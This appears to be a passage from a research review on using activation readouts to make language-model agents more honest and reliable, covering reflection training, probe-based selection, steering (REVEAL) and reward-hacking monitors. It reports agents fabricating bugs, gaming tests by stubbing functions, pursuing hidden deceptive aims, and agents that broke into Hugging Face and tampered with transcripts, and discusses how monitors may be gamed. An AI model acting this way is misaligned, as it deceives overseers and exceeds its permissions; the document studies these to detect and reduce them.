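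Z = 1 − (estimated faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

If an answer is more faithful than the group's average, the software multiplies the faithfulness part of that answer's advantage by 1 + Z. Among these more faithful answers, training therefore favours those the model judged accurately. The software does not apply this multiplier to answers at or below the average.

They trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten question sets covering subjects from science to mathematics. The faithfulness score in the table runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score measures the gap between the model's underlying confidence, estimated from repeated answers, and whether its answers are correct, so lower is better.

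| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Faithfulness improved a great deal. Both small models scored higher on faithfulness than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 0.70 with a prompt designed to elicit honest uncertainty, though Gemini answered far more questions correctly. The feedback helped Qwen most on unfamiliar material. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought Qwen to 0.75 on the kind of trivia it had trained on but only 0.20 on a set of questions about hallucination. With the feedback, it scored at least 0.82 on all ten question sets.

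The metacognitive part barely changed accuracy, which rose by one point for Llama and fell by two for Qwen relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. Both versions did better than the original models, but training also rewarded correct answers, so that gain is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

The choice of training questions had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues had each model rate in advance how well its wording would reflect its confidence, then trained it on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. Qwen's accuracy was 57% after this training but 23% after training on randomly chosen questions, which was less than half the original model's accuracy. Faithfulness still rose sharply with the random questions, to 0.76.

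It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the self-judgement itself. An estimate that is off by 0.3 gives a multiplier of 1.91, and one that is off by 0.5 still gives 1.75. The formula nearly doubles the weight of most of the faithful answers, regardless of how the model judged them. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't separate this general boost from the effect of accurate self-judgement, but a comparison with a fixed multiplier would.

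For an agent, the main advantage of this training is that it saves compute. A trained model can write a usable confidence estimate along with a single answer. The harness could estimate the same confidence by having the model answer ten times and comparing the results, but that would take a lot of compute on a task of several hundred steps. The tests used separate questions, so they do not show whether the estimates stay faithful deep into a task or whether an agent would act on them sensibly.

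### Training a model on what it would say if interrupted

Counterfactual Reflection Training, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produced the most striking change in behaviour, though it never asks the model to report a measured state. It is based on work with the Jacobian lens, which suggests that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. If so, changing what a model would say if asked about a situation might also change how it handles that situation without being asked.

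The experimenters gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, and cut off each run at a random turn. Some runs already contained misconduct. In one, the model had stopped a test from failing by replacing a function with a line that did nothing. Where each run was cut off, the experimenters inserted a question inviting the model to pause and consider what principles or honesty required.

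To produce the training answers, the experimenters showed Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Haiku wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs that applied the relevant principles to its task. The experimenters then removed the principles from the prompt and fine-tuned Haiku to write the same reflection without them. They trained only on the reflection, so the model received no examples of better conduct in the task.

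They evaluated the model without interrupting it or asking it to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had searched for software bugs, found none, and planted one in the code to have something to report. Haiku took over at that point and had to write a short progress summary. A second model graded each summary from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average fell from 0.25 to 0.07, mostly because Haiku openly admitted the fabrication where it had previously only given a careful reader enough information to work it out.

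The other test used 100 short role-plays. In each, the instructions gave the model a professional role with a hidden aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to raise fees, and a user then asked an innocent question. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, on a scale where 0 meant refusing and revealing the aim and 1 meant promoting it.

After training, the lens showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more often while the model was reading these prompts, before it wrote anything. To test whether the corresponding representations mattered, the experimenters suppressed them in both the original and the trained model.

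| Average dishonesty | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fabricated bugs, concepts suppressed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aims | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden aims, concepts suppressed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bugs, suppression undid almost all of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is good evidence that the training works through these concepts. The evidence is weaker for hidden aims. Suppression also made the original model more deceptive, so the fair comparison is between the two models with suppression applied to both. The gap between them was then 0.25, compared with 0.33 without suppression, so most of the improvement on hidden aims must depend on something else.

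The tests also covered only situations that called for a confession or a refusal. Every bug report was fabricated and every role had a hidden aim, so a model that had become suspicious of everything would also have scored well. Adding honest transcripts and harmless roles to the tests would show whether the trained model can tell the two kinds of case apart.

### Self-knowledge or principles?

Counterfactual Reflection Training is better described as instilling principles than as giving a model self-knowledge. The content of the reflections came from the constitution, and the experimenters did not compare it with any measurement of Haiku's internal state. The model may correctly report in a reflection that it has just cheated on a test, but it can learn that from the transcript, so the report would not count as self-knowledge by Geiping's criteria.

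Self-knowledge could still contribute. To write a good reflection, the model has to recognise what it is doing and connect that to a principle, and the training may help it recognise this sooner. The comparison with the untrained Haiku cannot show whether that mattered. A better control would train a second copy on equally long reflections about another agent's conduct, using the same principles. If that copy became just as honest, the first-person framing would have added nothing to the model's honesty.

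In either case, the model receives no readout while it works. The small classifiers that learned to predict their own activations also changed without receiving those predictions as input, so neither result shows that a readback channel would help. Reflection training does suggest another way to make agents more reliable, at least in what they report, and its bug-hunting transcripts are closer to long tasks than anything in the other training experiments. But Haiku only had to summarise work from another run, so the test did not measure whether the trained model would plant fewer bugs or finish more tasks in a run of its own.

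## Using the same readouts from outside the model

A harness or a developer can use a reading of a model's activations without showing it to the model. The harness can choose among several attempts, end a failing run or change the activations directly, and a developer can find runs that went wrong. If this works as well as showing the reading to the model, the readback channel adds nothing. For operational state, the two approaches sometimes performed similarly. For example, an agent with a fixed archiving rule solved nearly as many office tasks as the agent that could see VISTA's dashboard.

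### Choosing among finished attempts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and writes two independent answers. A probe can help only if one is right and the other wrong. If it then picks the right one with probability a, accuracy rises above that of a single answer by

p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

With p = 0.5 and a = 0.74, accuracy rises from 50% to 62%. This formula has no repair rate because the model doesn't have to fix anything. In the earlier experiments, most of an alarm's value was lost at the repair step. However, the model has to attempt every question twice. Also, a must be measured by comparing answers to the same question, since a probe that only recognises hard questions can't choose between two attempts at one of them. That may be why probe-guided selection failed for Yuan and colleagues, even though their probe was accurate.

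The 0.74 comes from Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026). A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times, so a probe can read every layer at four stages. On a separate task, ranking finished answers by quality, a probe at layer 8 picked a best answer 40% of the time after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% for guessing. Such probes also worked on an ordinary transformer, so the information can be read without looping.

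The study mainly tested whether an answer's correctness can be predicted from the activations before the model gives the answer. Earlier versions used everything up to the line with the final answer, but an audit found that 56% of the answers already contained the correct conclusion by then. The November 2026 version uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from answers that have no conclusion in those tokens.

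On 599 new logic questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the model's tokens. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin gave the baseline some facts about each question, such as how many steps its proof needed. The baseline then nearly matched the probe, scoring 0.681 to the probe's 0.683. The probe's predictions still reflected more than difficulty, because it picked the right answer in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question.

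The probe seems to have detected how soon an answer reached its conclusion. In most pairs the wrong answer got there sooner, and the probe did little better than chance on the rest. A small language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the visible text contained much of the signal. On school mathematics the probe picked the right answer in only 53% of pairs, which could be chance.

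Kirin then tested such probes for abstention, in which the software withholds the answers that the probe rates least likely to be right. With 70% of the answers kept, 92.6% of those were right, compared with 88.4% when the software ranked answers by visible features such as length and token probabilities. This probe read the reasoning up to the final-answer line, so it was partly checking conclusions that the model had already stated. In another test, a probe chose among four finished answers. On the 32 questions that had both right and wrong answers to choose from, it picked a right one 27 times, compared with 24 for the visible features and about 21 expected from guessing.

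Once several answers exist, software can also check whether they agree, which needs no access to activations. The early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included this agreement. Its advantage, if any, is that its reading comes sooner.

### Stopping attempts early

An early reading could save compute by ending weak attempts sooner. Kirin first tried this inside the loop, by splitting the computation into slightly altered branches and using a probe to select which ones continued. On nine tasks not used to train the probes, the branch with the best outcome survived 96 of 99 pruning decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in 35 of all 48 tasks every branch had the same outcome, so no decision could have been wrong.

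A second test pruned whole answers. The model began six answers to each of 180 hard logic questions. After 80 tokens, the probe picked two to continue, and once those were finished, it picked one of them. This method answered 45.6% of the questions correctly, better than 95% of random prunings. When the probe instead picked from three or four finished answers, the figures were 40.6% and 42.2%, but both differences from 45.6% are small enough to be chance.

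Pruning also used more tokens than finishing three answers, 868 per question against 814. Answers averaged only about 270 tokens, so reading 80 tokens of each of six took a large share of the total. Pruning is more likely to save tokens on long tasks, where a run can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of them after the first few steps. Researchers have begun to try this with agents. *REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ruan and colleagues that uses a series of probes to abort agents' runs that look likely to fail.

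A controller that stops runs also has an easier decision to make than an agent that receives a warning. It only has to estimate whether a fresh start is likely to do better than the current run, without identifying what went wrong.

### Steering an agent automatically

Software can also act on a reading by changing the activations. A threshold controller would take a reading before each step and add a steering direction only when the reading was too high or too low. The earlier formula for an alarm still applies, but r is now the chance that steering corrects the error, and q is the chance that unneeded steering does harm.

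REVEAL, an October 2026 system, steers agents on long tasks with open-loop control, so it has no threshold for when to intervene. It uses readouts beforehand to find informative moments in recorded runs, then applies the same push before every response, regardless of the agent's state.

The recorded runs come from a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempted each task four times. Du and colleagues need only the text of these runs and whether each succeeded. They feed the text through the smaller model they want to improve and record its activations from just before each response to the end of it. The software then pairs moments from a successful run with moments from a failed run of the same task.

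The paired moments are similar in how far the activations moved when the last tool result arrived, and in how highly the Jacobian lens ranked the words of the upcoming response just before it began. The software keeps the half of the pairs that differ most in how the model carried the feedback forward, meaning how much of the movement persisted through the response and whether the next tool result moved the activations in the same direction.

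For each moment it keeps, the software calculates how the activations changed from just before the response to the response itself. It subtracts the failed run's change from the successful run's and averages the differences over all pairs and tasks. This gives one direction for each model and benchmark. The software adds that direction at a single layer, at the last token before each response, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

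Du and colleagues tested three open-weight models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 500 questions from the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, with tools allowed. In the table, "written advice" is a fixed instruction to revise assumptions after feedback and avoid pointless repetition. "Simple steering" builds a direction from the same kind of runs without selecting specific moments in them.

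| Share solved | Unmodified | Written advice | Simple steering | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.7% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.2% | 14.6% | 24.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.0% | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 25.8% |
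| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.8% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 12.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, REVEAL solved five or six more tasks per model than the unmodified agents. Chance could explain that for any one model, but REVEAL did better in all six comparisons, and its combined gain of 58 answers out of 1,500 on the exam is unlikely to be chance. The steered Qwen agent averaged 144,000 input tokens per task, a quarter of what the unmodified agent used, and finished in 14 rounds instead of 23. Qwen fine-tuned on the same recorded runs solved 32 terminal tasks, compared with 35 for REVEAL.

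The largest limitation is that the recorded runs came from the same benchmarks used for testing. For example, the Terminal-Bench direction for Qwen was computed from 124 runs of 33 tasks that were also in the test. One averaged direction can hardly store the solutions to 33 tasks, but it may well encode habits that suit this benchmark. Du and colleagues also chose the layer and strength by experiment, and they acknowledge that they have not tested transfer to new tasks.

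The Jacobian lens accounts for at most a small part of REVEAL's improvement. The difference in results between REVEAL and simple steering comes from REVEAL's selection of moments, and the lens supplies one of the four measurements used in that selection. REVEAL's advantage over simple steering is seven terminal tasks out of 267 attempts and 26 exam answers out of 1,500, and neither gain is clearly more than chance.

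Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's own weights and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. None consistently changed how many questions the looped model solved, though the tests were small. A direction can predict success without causing it, and Kirin suggests that steering may have failed because nothing in training had tied these directions to outcomes.

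### Alerting a developer

A developer mostly wants to know about problems that an agent would not report. One is reward hacking, where a model scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader. The transcript may not show this. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

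Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes for reward hacking from a direction in the activations, which it found by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests. Another described an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in an almost invisible signal. Goodfire reports that the probes caught hacks that a language model reading the agent's reasoning had missed, and that they generalized well beyond their training data.

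The texts show that the direction is related to gaming a measure, but none of them shows the model gaming one. An agent repairing a faulty grader or writing about Goodhart's law might set off the same probe. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* supports this concern. It studied agents in a simulated household and a simulated shop, and concluded that a reward-hacking score computed from activations is not enough without information about the decision the agent faces.

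Goodfire tested three leading open-weight models and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The rate is so high partly because the count includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution. At such rates, a controller that stopped every flagged run would stop most runs. Goodfire also proposes using the probes to find broken environments and impossible tasks so that developers can fix them before further training. This seems the better use because it needs only a rough rate for each task and can tolerate some false alarms.

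Activation monitors can also be unnecessary. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the experimenter trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic with a planted bug in the checker. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as matching strings. The model had learned only crude hacks, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that conceal their cheating. Probes could give an earlier warning, and Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, propose reading them while the model is still writing.

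### What monitoring costs

Monitoring a model through these readouts takes very little extra compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected attempts to get around a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no added computation. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 monitors at once on Gemma 2 9B, and the system kept 97–98% of its normal speed. Each monitor was a short logical rule over a few features from a sparse autoencoder, so a person could see why it had triggered.

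Errors are a bigger problem than compute. Those monitors averaged 80.5% accuracy over 24 test tasks, and at that rate nearly 200 of the 1,000 would be wrong about any given text. Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms at scale. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If nearly all of those were harmless, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand would raise about 481,000 false alarms, far more than people could read. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using probes as a first stage, so that a slower and more accurate classifier examines only what the probes flag. Probes trained on short texts also often fail on long ones, which makes agents harder to monitor.

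### Controller or model?

A controller responds the same way every time and uses no space in the prompt. Text that the agent reads can't make the controller ignore a reading. A model can overlook a warning, as agents often do with error messages, or react badly to a correct one, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it cut tasks short. Showing a model a safety monitor's score also risks teaching it to game the monitor.

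But the controller has only the score. If a probe suggests that the code is broken, the agent's context may show that it has just removed a function and is about to replace it, so the warning can wait. The agent can also run a test to check the warning. A fixed rule can run the test too, but it can't work out which test is relevant. So a controller should do best where the same response is nearly always right, such as discarding the weaker of two attempts, and a model should do best where the right response depends on the details of the task.

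The study by Goel and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison for activations. Its probes were more useful when an outside program used them to choose among continuations than when they were used to prompt the model to recheck its work. This favours the outside program, but the comparison was uneven because the program had extra samples to choose from, while the model received a fixed instruction without the score and had no tools for checking.

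### Is interpretability the source of the gains?

Some of these uses make a system more reliable without making the model more capable. Abstention removes doubtful answers and leaves the rest unchanged. Selection raises the number of problems solved, but it works only when the model has already produced a right answer. Steering is the only use here that changed what an agent did on a long task, and REVEAL's results are the best evidence so far that access to activations can make an agent finish more of its work.

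Even there, most of the useful information came from outside the smaller model. REVEAL learned what success looks like from a stronger model's runs and from graders that were given the outcomes of those runs. Applying this information through the smaller model's activations was convenient and apparently worked better than putting it in the prompt, since the written advice helped less and lowered Gemma's score on Terminal-Bench. The advice was generic, though, and Du and colleagues did not test instructions drawn from the same recorded runs. Kirin's text readers also suggest that activations were not the main source of useful information, because a model trained on labelled outcomes could often predict success from text alone.

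Developers can also use readouts only during training. Goodfire has rewarded a model according to probes for hallucination, which it ran on a frozen copy so that the model in training could not learn to evade them. In November 2026 the company applied a similar method to cheating. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that it gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to look almost every time, and Goodfire says that rewards based on probes sharply reduced their tendency to cheat. The models were about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones. If the method also works at full size, a model could learn from its readouts in training and not need them afterward, so a readback channel would add less.
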